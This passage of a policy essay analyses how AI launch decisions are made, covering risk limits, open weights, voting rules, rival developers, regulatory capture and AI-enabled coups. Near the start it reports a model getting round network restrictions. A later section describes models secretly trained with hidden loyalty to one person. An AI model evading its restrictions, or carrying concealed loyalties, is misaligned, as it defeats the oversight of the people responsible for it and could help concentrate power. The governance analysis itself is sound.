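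The stop also has to work quickly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The company had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got round network restrictions on 20 September. Such a system still depends on somebody noticing the problem and being willing to give the order.

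The worked example shows how much the speed of detection matters. If attackers found a way to remove all the model's safeguards, the model would add risk at its original rate of 4 per cent a year, or about 0.011 percentage points a day. A developer that found and closed the gap in four days would have used nearly half of its yearly ceiling of 0.1 per cent, and one that took a little more than nine days would have used all of it.

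### Why open weights need a stricter test

A developer cannot recall published weights or stop users from removing the safeguards, so it should calculate the risk as if there were no safeguards. The hospital model would then add a risk of 4 per cent a year, 40 times the ceiling. It raises each attacker's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, and would pass only if that figure were 0.005 or less.

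The ceiling should also cover as long as attackers could benefit from the copies. If the copies remained useful for five years and nothing else changed, the chance of at least one extra successful attack would be about 18 per cent. To keep the five-year total to 0.1 per cent, the model could add only about 0.001 percentage points to each attempt. In practice, hospitals would improve their defences and newer models might make the old one irrelevant, so the real chance of an extra attack could be lower. But a developer that relies on this should explain who will improve the defences and how soon.

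Some open models would still pass easily because equally capable ones are already free to download, and publishing new ones may help researchers and small companies that can't afford commercial access. The comparison must be with a model that attackers can already obtain, not with one that a competitor keeps on its own computers or is expected to publish.

Uuk and colleagues say that developers preparing to publish a model's weights should include a staged release through controlled access. The developer could then study misuse, share its findings with defenders and give them time to repair their systems before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. It would also have to test the model after trying to remove its safeguards, since attackers will try to remove them too. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge usually fail against determined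 users. Leaving the knowledge out of the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection in complex fields such as science and engineering, so it is a better basis for an open release than training the model to refuse.

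## Combining the judgements of several deciders

Careful people can apply the same test to the same model and still disagree. The hypothetical hospital model added a risk of somewhere between 0.01 and 0.8 per cent a year, and the limit was 0.1 per cent, so one expert could reasonably approve it while another refused. Whether it launches then depends on the voting rule, which may require a single yes, a majority or unanimity.

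### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few of them "could do little harm". The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not, but their restraint made no difference once one man thought it was a good idea. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the actor with the most optimistic estimate effectively decides for all of them.

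A harmful launch can be approved even if no decider is selfish or biased. In their model, each decider wants to launch only if doing so would do more good than harm, and estimates the launch's value with a random error that is as likely to be too low as too high. If each decider has a chance p of mistaking a harmful launch for a good one, the chance that at least one of N independent deciders approves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which grows with each extra decider.

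Suppose there are five deciders and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a harmful launch. If one yes is enough, the launch goes ahead in 41 per cent of cases (1 − 0.9^5). Majority rule reduces this to 0.9 per cent, and requiring all five to agree reduces it to 0.001 per cent.

Requiring unanimous agreement increases the chance of blocking a good launch. If each of five deciders independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good launch, a unanimity rule blocks 41 per cent of good launches.

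| Yes votes needed, out of five | Harmful launch goes ahead | Good launch is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Rival AI developers are closest to the first row, since none of them needs another's permission to launch. A developer can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below her estimate because the highest bidder has probably overestimated. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only if it estimates the value to be at least one standard deviation above zero, whereas a single actor could act on any positive estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw that afflicts all agents. A developer that sees four competent rivals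 holding back similar models should ask what they might have noticed.

A majority vote works better if the actors can communicate. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. These scientists had far less money at stake than AI companies do. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the means to do it. A vote among AI developers would be skewed in this way.

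*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would probably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record is unclear, but suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. The objection is also stronger for leaks than for launches, because an employee who reveals a hidden danger informs other people's decision, while a developer that launches alone makes it for them.

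### Shared evidence and shared incentives

The figures in the table assume that the five deciders make their mistakes independently. Secret ballots do not guarantee this, because people who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence, as *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that many expert panels do. Those deciding on a launch usually would too, since all five would read the same test results, probably supplied by the developer.

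Suppose half of each decider's mistakes come from a misleading test report that all five believe. Each is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but a harmful launch now passes a majority vote in 5.1 per cent of cases and a unanimous vote in 5.0 per cent. Requiring unanimity is then barely safer than requiring a majority, and about 5,000 times as likely to fail as when the deciders' mistakes are independent. Adding voters who read the same report would not help, but having a second team run its own tests would.

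Shared incentives push everyone's mistakes in the same direction. If all five deciders own shares in the developer, and this raises each one's chance of wrongly approving a harmful launch from 10 to 30 per cent, a majority will approve it 16 per cent of the time. If it raises the chance to 60 per cent, a majority will approve it 68 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single member deciding alone. Giving a veto to one outsider whose chance of error was still only 10 per cent would cut either figure to 10 per cent or less.

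Discussion lets members share what they know, but it also makes their reasoning more alike, so they should write down their estimates before they talk.

### When one veto should be enough

The best voting rule depends on which mistake costs more. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, prove a general result that is easy to work through for five deciders who are each right 90 per cent of the time. Such a decider is nine times as likely to approve a good launch as a harmful one. Each independent yes therefore multiplies the odds that the launch is good by nine, and each no divides them by nine. If the odds were even before the vote, the launch is worth making when:

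9^(yes votes − no votes) > cost of a wrong launch / cost of a wrong refusal

Suppose five deciders judge independently, each is right 90% of the time, and the odds that launching is right start out even. A vote of three to two for launching then makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is right, four to one makes them 729 to 1, and five to nil makes them 59,049 to 1. Majority rule is best if a wrong launch would do up to nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If it would do between nine and 729 times as much, four of the five should have to agree. Above 729 times, all five should have to agree, and above 59,049 times, even a unanimous yes is not enough to justify launching.

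Suppose delaying a good model by three months would cost $10 million. If a wrong launch would cost $50 million because the developer could reverse it within a day, the ratio of the cost of a wrong launch to the cost of delay is five, and a majority should decide. If the developer plans to publish the weights and a mistake would cost $20 billion, the ratio is 2,000 and one veto should be enough to block the launch. But if the veto were permanent and cost $2 billion in lost benefits, the ratio would fall to ten, and four votes out of five should be enough to launch. A veto is therefore easiest to justify when the harm is irreversible and delay costs little. It should expire after a fixed period unless its holder gives new reasons for renewing it.

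These limits also depend on how common harmful proposals are. If only one in ten is harmful, the odds that a proposal is harmless are 9 to 1 before anyone votes. Every limit is then nine times as high, so a majority should decide up to a ratio of 81.

Shared evidence matters even more here. If the misleading report could lead everyone to reject a good launch as easily as to approve a harmful one, five yes votes would give odds of only about 14 to 1 that the launch is good. A launch that might do 100 times as much harm as a delay would need odds above 100 to 1, so it should wait for separate evidence, however many people approve it.

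People who hold a veto may hesitate to use it. A doubtful member of a five-person panel may reason that her no matters only if the other four have said yes, and that four competent people are probably right. Laslier and Weibull show that members with similar aims and beliefs have no reason to vote against their own judgement if the voting rule reflects how bad each kind of mistake would be. Publishing each person's vote afterwards can also encourage honesty if members care about their reputations.

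### Rivals who will launch anyway

A developer has less reason to hold back the more likely a rival is to launch anyway, so the developer needs to estimate that probability. Suppose the first launch of a certain kind of model would cause 1,000 expected deaths, and a second would add 50. The developer's own model would save 100 lives that no rival's would. If the rival is certain to launch, holding back prevents 50 deaths but fails to save 100 lives, so the developer should launch. If the rival is 80 per cent likely to launch, holding back prevents 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 50, or 240, expected deaths, which outweighs the 100 lives not saved. Launching becomes the better choice only when the rival is at least about 95 per cent likely to launch.

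Each company's prediction can also help make the others' predictions come true. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect each competitor's decision about whether to lead, although a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would have to count it. If competitors also believe they are more careful than their rivals, those who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to race. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, but Bostrom's actors go wrong because they misjudge the common good, while these competitors can end up in a race even if they agree about the danger.

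Commitments might end such a race, though better estimates would not. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes commitments that one actor can make alone from those that need the consent of several, and unconditional commitments from those that depend on what others do. A developer could promise to hold back a model for as long as named rivals held back theirs, with outsiders checking. If a rival made the same promise, each company would have a reason to keep its word, because breaking it would release the other. The clauses about rivals in companies' current frameworks instead mainly set out when a company may do less for safety.

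Some rivals will refuse to be bound by a vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations able to cool the planet, four of which agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for excluding the fifth, since it would influence the others without giving anything up. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that wants a vote on its competitors' launches but won't accept a vote against its own.

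A nearby rival or attacker can also be a reason for partial restraint. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a contest between people repairing software and an adversary attacking it. A public release gives both sides the newest model, while early access for defenders leaves the adversary one generation behind. Early access was the better choice in 80 to 95 per cent of simulated cases, depending on the model, with Claude Mythos Preview at the top of that range. Defenders would lose this advantage if the adversary stole the model or obtained an equally good one elsewhere.

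Deciders who disagree about values can become rivals. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes two nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do. They may instead race to build their own, which would leave both less time to make their systems safe.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Voting reduces error only if there is a correct answer, and *Jury Theorems* notes that philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one. If two regulators disagree about whether a model adds 0.04 or 0.4 per cent to the yearly risk, they can commission another test. Another test won't settle the dispute if both accept 0.4 per cent, but one thinks the medical benefits justify it and the other thinks nobody may impose it on patients without their consent. To find out which kind of dispute they have, each can vote again assuming the other's risk estimate is right.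 If the votes stay the same, the dispute is about values.

A single decider can also be unsure which moral theory is right. One method is to score every option under every theory, multiply each score by the decider's credence in that theory (how likely they think it is to be correct), and add up the results for each option. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) examines this method using the example of pandemic lockdowns.

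Suppose a medical model would save many lives but would also help criminals attack hospitals whose patients never use it. The developer could release it to everyone, release it only to selected hospitals while others repair their software, or hold it back. The credences and scores in this example are invented.

| Moral view | Credence | General release | Limited release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
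| Greatest expected benefit | 45% | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Consent of the people at risk | 30% | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Fair sharing of risks and benefits | 25% | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| Weighted score | | 50 | 75 | 42.5 |

Limited release wins comfortably, but only because the table puts all three theories on one scale. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) defends the method for cases where the theories are comparable. A believer in consent might reply that imposing a deadly risk on strangers is ten times as serious as its score in the table. Multiplying that row by ten puts holding back ahead, by 312.5 to 264, and no experiment can show which scale is right. Even a theory with a credence of 1 per cent could determine the decision if the stakes under it were enormous.

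The "moral parliament" avoids the common scale. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea, calling it "a kind of metaphor", and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it. The decider imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decider's credence in it, here 45, 30 and 25. The delegates bargain as if a lottery would pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The imaginary lottery gives even a large party a reason to compromise.

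If all the delegates voted for their favourite option, the lottery would give general release a 45 per cent chance, holding back 30 per cent and limited release 25 per cent. By their own scores, the benefit delegates could expect 62.5 from that lottery, the consent delegates 47.5 and the fairness delegates 46.5. Limited release would give them 70, 70 and 90 for certain, so all of them should agree to it. Multiplying the consent scores by ten would not change this, because each group compares the options only on its own scale.

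The main objection to the parliament is that nobody has settled its rules, and the rules can determine the result. If whoever set the agenda left out limited release, and delegates voted for the option they preferred, holding back would beat general release by 55 votes to 45, whereas weighting by credence would choose general release by 50 to 42.5. Newberry and Ord also concede that a parliament may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case the order of the votes can decide the outcome. The delegates represent theories the decider is considering, not people, so the patient in Nairobi has no delegate. The parliament is a good way to look for compromises, but it doesn't give a decider authority over the people at risk.

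### What the decision record must contain

Van de Poel argues that a government would sound technocratic if it defended a lockdown by citing a weighted score, because citing the score doesn't explain why the decision was right. He thinks deciders should be able to state their moral reasons and explain why, on balance, those reasons favour the decision.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the basis of a decision under four headings: the decision itself, who makes it, its purpose, and the consequence of each possible error. Its example is a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. Wrongly refusing to sign could lead to extinction, while a country that halted could lose medical and economic benefits and fall behind countries that carried on. Writing down both errors makes it harder to overlook the harm either choice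 could do. When several named people decide on a launch, the record also needs to include each person's own entries under these headings.

| Entry | What each decider writes | What a reviewer can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and vote | The probability of serious harm and a vote, before and after discussion | Whether the group talked someone out of a sound warning |
| Evidence and interests | Which results they read, who produced them, and any stake in the outcome | How independent the votes were |
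| Values | Their moral reasons, and whether another person's risk estimate would change their vote | Whether the dispute was about facts |
| Rivals | Which rival they expect to launch, by what date, and how probably | Whether the rival did |
| Dissent | The objection in the dissenter's own words, a prediction that could count against it, and the majority's reply | Whether the prediction came true |

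One harmless launch does not refute a dissenter who put the chance of serious trouble at 20 per cent. A series of launches is more informative. Suppose she gives that figure for each of 20 launches, while the majority says 2 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least three launches will cause serious trouble is 79 per cent if she is right and 0.7 per cent if the majority is right.

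Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record, so a dissenter should also predict smaller events, such as outsiders bypassing the model's safeguards within a week. If she wins the vote and the model isn't released, nobody will see what it would have done, so a reviewer can look only at what happened when someone else launched a similar model.

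## How deciders can entrench their own advantage, and what prevents it

A launch decision can follow every step of a sound procedure and still favour the people who made it. They may only profit from it, as the owners of any successful product do. They entrench themselves when they use the decision to make their advantage harder to remove later. For example, a company that earns $1 billion from a launch can lose its customers to a better competitor the following year, but it may keep its lead much longer if it also gets to write the safety standard for its competitors. People often entrench themselves without meaning to be dishonest, so choosing decent deciders is not enough to prevent it.

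### Criteria the decider already meets

Developers can gain an advantage by choosing which safety test counts after they see the results. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any single test, and its developer runs five independent tests. If the developer has to name the decisive test beforehand, the model's chance of passing stays at 20 per cent. If the developer can choose afterwards, the chance rises to 67 per cent, because the model has to pass only one of the five. The developer can then publish that result and call the others experimental.

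Companies can also use laws to entrench their advantage. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on American AI policy about the industry's influence. A former congressional staffer told them that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little but force competitors to spend money catching up. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies present demographic variety in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, though it covers hardly any of the problems their systems create.

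A standard may be good even if its author already meets it. The author may have been the only company to take the danger seriously, and its record shows that others could do the same. Anthropic's draft bill could be a sensible law even though it would probably have protected the company in June 2026. One way to check a standard is to ask the decider which of its own past or planned models would have failed it. If the decider can't name any, somebody else should review the standard.

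### Harms the decider does not notice

Deciders can apply a criterion honestly and still count only the harms that people like themselves would notice. D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) call this the "privilege hazard" in *“Data Feminism” Presents an Intersectional Feminist Way to Think About Data Science*. People in comfortable positions are badly placed to see problems that never affect them.

D'Ignazio and Klein give the example of face-analysis software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist. She and Timnit Gebru then evaluated three commercial systems and found that they misclassified darker-skinned women up to 44 times as often as lighter-skinned men. Women of colour made up a tiny fraction of both the training data and the test data for such software, so a system could score well while failing these women. A ratio like this can be very large when the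 lower error rate is close to zero, but a simple comparison by sex and skin colour would have revealed the problem. D'Ignazio and Klein point out that nobody who wrote, tested or used the software had thought to look.

Hiring patterns can make such oversights likely. Suppose a model harms only people with a trait that 5 per cent of the public have. A team of 20 testers picked at random from the public would have a 64 per cent chance of including someone with the trait. If the testers were instead picked at random from the company's staff, and only 0.5 per cent of staff had the trait, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

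*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) applies the principles of data feminism to AI research and proposes two new ones, on environmental impact and consent. Applying the new principles could bring in people a developer's staff rarely meet, such as the neighbours of a data centre. For the invented model that might help criminals attack hospitals, the developer could pay nurses and technicians in Nairobi to look for dangers before the launch. It could not recruit someone from every affected group, so it would also need a way for outsiders to report harms after the launch. Regulators and citizens' panels have blind spots too, especially if all their members come from one country.

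### Early access for the decider and its partners

A developer always has the first chance to use its own model. Suppose a new model lets a company's researchers work one and a half times as fast, and the company keeps it internal for six months. The researchers will do nine months' work in that time, which adds three months to the company's lead. If they use the extra progress to build a better model and keep that one internal too, the lead will grow again. Delaying a public launch can therefore make the company more powerful, even if the delay looks cautious.

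Developers can also share this advantage with partners of their choice. Westword reports that about 50 companies and organisations got early access to Claude Mythos. There was a good safety reason for giving them a head start, but whoever draws up such a list also decides which hospitals and banks must wait. A bank on the list can fix its systems before its competitors do, and may learn about weaknesses in software that they all use.

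Early access is easier to justify if the developer publishes the conditions for getting it, allows other organisations in equal danger to apply, and limits partners to defensive work. The developer should also set a date when access ends unless an outside reviewer agrees to extend it. Even then, the developer would keep its own head start unless outsiders knew when internal use began and could examine the model soon afterwards.

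### Writing the rules that bind rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when companies steer their regulator's decisions towards their own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the danger is greatest where technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms control most of the resources. All three conditions apply to advanced AI. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help from people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the companies.

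Wei and his colleagues define capture more strictly than many commentators do. They require both that industry influenced a policy and that the policy goes against the public interest. By this definition, a company that persuades a regulator to correct a technical mistake has not captured the regulator.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of possible channels of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

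| Channel | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for research and supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data while publicising good uses |
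| Status | 7 | Officials wanting to associate with famous executives |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and events |

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They were mainly worried that industry would get weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. According to a count cited in the study, 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023 worked for industry.

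The interviews are good evidence of how companies try to influence policy, but they cannot establish how often those attempts succeed. The researchers did not choose interviewees at random, and they looked for harmful influence, not for cases where industry had improved a rule. Fifteen interviews identified agenda-setting as a channel of influence and seven identified status, but these counts do not measure how powerful each channel is. The interviews also took place before the main American and European rules on advanced AI were in force, and interviewees expected more officials to leave for industry jobs once companies had regulations to deal with.

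In a later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues identify 27 mechanisms of capture and report 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The two most common types were influencing how people talk about AI and evading the law, for example by interpreting copyright or privacy rules in contentious ways. The paper uses stronger language than the earlier study, describing governments as complicit and calling on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency.

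The researchers' evidence supports the claim that these tactics are varied and familiar, but it doesn't show how much policy companies have captured, which the researchers say they did not try to measure. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the articles they analyzed came from coverage of large AI events. Executives make many speeches at these events, so the coverage may exaggerate the role of public argument compared with private meetings.

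Voluntary standards can also shape later laws. In October 2026, the White House and some leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He welcomes much of it but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. One of Wei's interviewees said that earlier voluntary promises "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. If Congress later copies such a standard into law, the companies will have written much of the law's first draft.

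### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often welcome strict regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Suppose an AI licence costs a company $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. The large company might support the licence even if the licence did nothing for safety.

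A revenue threshold answers much of this objection. California's law on advanced models places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom the same $20 million would be less than 4 per cent of revenue. An economist whom Wei and his colleagues interviewed also doubted that rules would be the main barrier for newcomers when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another interviewee said that AI companies weren't trying to keep competitors out through regulation because their products weren't yet commercially successful. This argument was reasonable in early 2024 but is much weaker now that the leading companies have large sales to protect.

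Revenue does not measure danger, so a revenue threshold could exempt a dangerous model. A new company with rich investors and no customers could train a model that helps people make biological weapons. It would be better to exempt small companies from fees and routine paperwork but still require the safety test, and to have the government pay for it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It opposes a central regulator because it expects pressure from many other groups whose work AI threatens, including doctors, lawyers, teachers and the media. For example, a medical association might call a model unsafe to protect its members from competition. If the regulator could refuse a launch only because of a few catastrophic dangers, such groups would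 have fewer grounds for asking it to block a model.

Private interests can also influence launch decisions when there is no regulator. Critics of an AI agency predict that industry would capture it, but Rasser argues that the lack of a proper institution is what lets "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes", as when the government acted on Amazon's report about Anthropic's model in June. He is right that the present arrangement is already open to capture. But the June order lasted only 18 days, whereas a captured agency could favour the same companies for years. His argument supports creating an agency only if it comes with the protections against capture that he also recommends.

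### Governments have interests too

Officials may restrain a powerful company to protect the public, but also because they want to use its models or punish its managers. Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* recounts the dispute that led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In June 2024, Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a contract that restricted the use of Anthropic's model for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 with basically the same limits. That autumn, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, decided the limits were too onerous and tried to renegotiate them.

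An elected government has good reason not to let a supplier set military policy, and the Pentagon could have bought another company's model. But the Pentagon also gave Anthropic a label that it normally reserves for companies such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Rasser adds that Michael publicly called Dario Amodei a liar with a "god-complex". This shows why a company might expect to suffer for refusing the government, and why an official with a personal grievance should have no part in deciding on the company's next launch. It does not prove that the export controls in June were retaliation.

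The power to stop a launch can also be used to control speech. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the American government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could endanger constitutionally protected speech. An official might get a company to change its model's political answers just by hinting that the next approval could take longer. In China, control of speech is already an explicit part of approval.

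A government may also want to keep capable models for itself. The executive order of June 2026 already lets officials see new models before a developer's other partners do. Westword reports that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give Mythos to more organisations. The objection might have been reasonable, because every extra user gives attackers another way to get access. But Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that one plan discussed in May would have made the National Security Agency one of the reviewers. The agency both defends computer systems and breaks into them, so it could have an interest in keeping a newly discovered weakness secret.

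In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a pattern in which officials limit advanced models to trusted partners and move control of AI policy to the intelligence agencies. He does not think they are acting out of malice. They often partly reverse these decisions, but some of the extra control remains, and he fears this will lead to "self-entrenching power concentration". He accepts that the security risks are real and looks for ways to address them that also distribute power. That is a better aim than rejecting all secrecy, because some information about a model could help attackers.

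### Using an AI system to seize or keep power

In the most extreme case, the decider uses the AI system itself to take over a country or stay in office illegally. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why advanced AI could make this easier. People who want to rule by force have always needed soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, a future leader might not need their cooperation.

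Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways deciders could entrench their own advantage. A head of state might openly insist that military AI systems obey him personally. Someone at a developer might secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to serve its users, and the model might pass on that loyalty when it helped build its successors. A few executives or officials might have exclusive access to a model far better than any other at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

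A few people inside the company may have a version of the model that does not refuse to help with a coup, and a reviewer who examines only the public version would miss this danger. The reviewer should find out who can use the unrestricted version, whether any one person can change the model's training alone, and whether someone independent of these people keeps a record of how the unrestricted version is used.

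Making AI systems reliably obedient makes them less likely to escape human control, but it also gives more power to whoever operates them. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone, including the developer's own leaders, seize power. They also want governments to buy AI from several companies. Requiring models to obey the law would help against a private conspiracy, but less against a president who could change the law or appoint the judges who interpret it.

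Nobody has yet used advanced AI to carry out a coup, so the argument that someone could rests on how rulers have depended on other people. Rival companies and loyal parts of the government would probably have advanced AI too, which could help them resist. The argument is still strong enough to justify precautions that take little effort now. Requiring two people to approve any change to a model's loyalties would hardly delay an honest developer, and the rule would be hard to introduce once someone had enough power to refuse it.

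### Fixing today's values for the future

A decider could also entrench its moral views. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean an event that makes one set of values last for an extremely long time. Suppose each generation has a one-in-five chance of abandoning some widely held value. The value then has an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten generations. If AI teachers, advisers and officials all defended it, and reduced the chance of abandonment to one in 100 per generation, its chance of surviving ten generations would rise to 90 per cent.

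AI systems that preserved a value would be welcome if people had chosen the right one, but earlier generations were often confident and wrong. In 1800 slavery was legal in much of the world, and almost no country let women vote. AI systems that preserved the moral consensus of 1800 would have made both injustices harder to end.

Current chatbots are far from locking in a set of values. Developers often rewrite the rules for their models, competing models disagree, and people can ignore what they say. Lock-in would become a serious danger if a few systems ran important institutions and nobody could replace them. Before approving such a use, a decider should establish how a later government could change the system's values, and whether the system might resist. If a system's weights are open, the developer can't withdraw the copies, but other people can retrain them to follow different values.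 A permanent ban on a kind of AI would also impose today's judgement on later generations, which is another reason for bans to expire.

### Choosing without knowing your own position

All these mechanisms depend on deciders knowing how a decision will affect them. Under hypothetical consent, people imagine choosing without that knowledge, behind what Rawls called a "veil of ignorance". Iason Gabriel proposed choosing principles for AI this way in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He thought people would probably choose different principles for a consumer product than for AI used in schools, hospitals and the welfare system. For advanced AI, they might insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off people.

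In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in five experiments. They recruited 2,508 people, mostly in Britain. Gabriel was one of the researchers, most of whom worked for the AI company DeepMind. Each participant played in a group of four, with each player harvesting trees from a separate field. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the experiments participants believed they were playing with humans.

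Participants had to choose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. The assistant could either help the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the richest fields. Some participants knew which field they had before they chose. The others chose behind the veil of ignorance and learned which field they had afterwards.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off |
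|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with written descriptions | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the first | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants moved a figure around a virtual field | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off than people who knew their position. For example, if half the people who knew their position made that choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of people behind the veil did. The larger experiments give the most reliable estimates. In the first, the true odds ratio could plausibly have been from 2.7 to 37.6.

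The researchers then randomly gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second experiment, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to gain from the other principle. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. The veil did not have this effect on people who had chosen the largest total harvest. When that choice stopped benefiting them, 29 per cent of those who had made it behind the veil kept it, compared with 33 per cent of those who had known their position.

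The first experiment gives some evidence against the old objection that choices behind the veil depend only on how much people dislike risk. Attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in those choices, while whether people mentioned fairness explained 51 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

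The experiments are good evidence that people choose differently when they know their own position, but weaker evidence of what they would choose for a real launch. The harvesting bonus was at most £1.50, nobody risked their life, and participants could not reject the AI assistant. They also had only two principles to choose from, although past experiments have found support for a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. The failure of the fifth experiment suggests that wording matters too, so whoever describes the options could influence the result.

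An institution can hide some information from its deciders to reduce bias, although an executive will always know which company she runs. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* looks for ways to do this, drawing on Rawls's veil of ignorance and research into deliberate ignorance. A regulator could, for instance, set a limit before any company has test results, or have reviewers judge the results without knowing whose model produced them. Reviewers might still recognise a famous model from its answers. They would also eventually need to know who the developer is, because one that has broken earlier promises deserves less trust.

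### What each safeguard blocks

Blinding keeps deciders from knowing which choice serves their interests, while other safeguards limit how far they can act on those interests. No single safeguard stops every form of entrenchment, and each has drawbacks.

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Different people set the criteria and apply them | Choosing a test to suit a particular model | The people who set the criteria may not know what is practical |
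| Recusal, in which people with a stake step aside | Deciding in one's own favour | Excludes many knowledgeable people |
| Random selection of reviewers or panel members | Picking friendly judges | The draw can produce an inexperienced or lopsided group |
| Published reasons | Hidden favours and retaliation | May reveal methods of attack, and the stated reasons may not be the real ones |
| Court review | Punishing opponents and exceeding legal powers | Slow, and judges need technical help |
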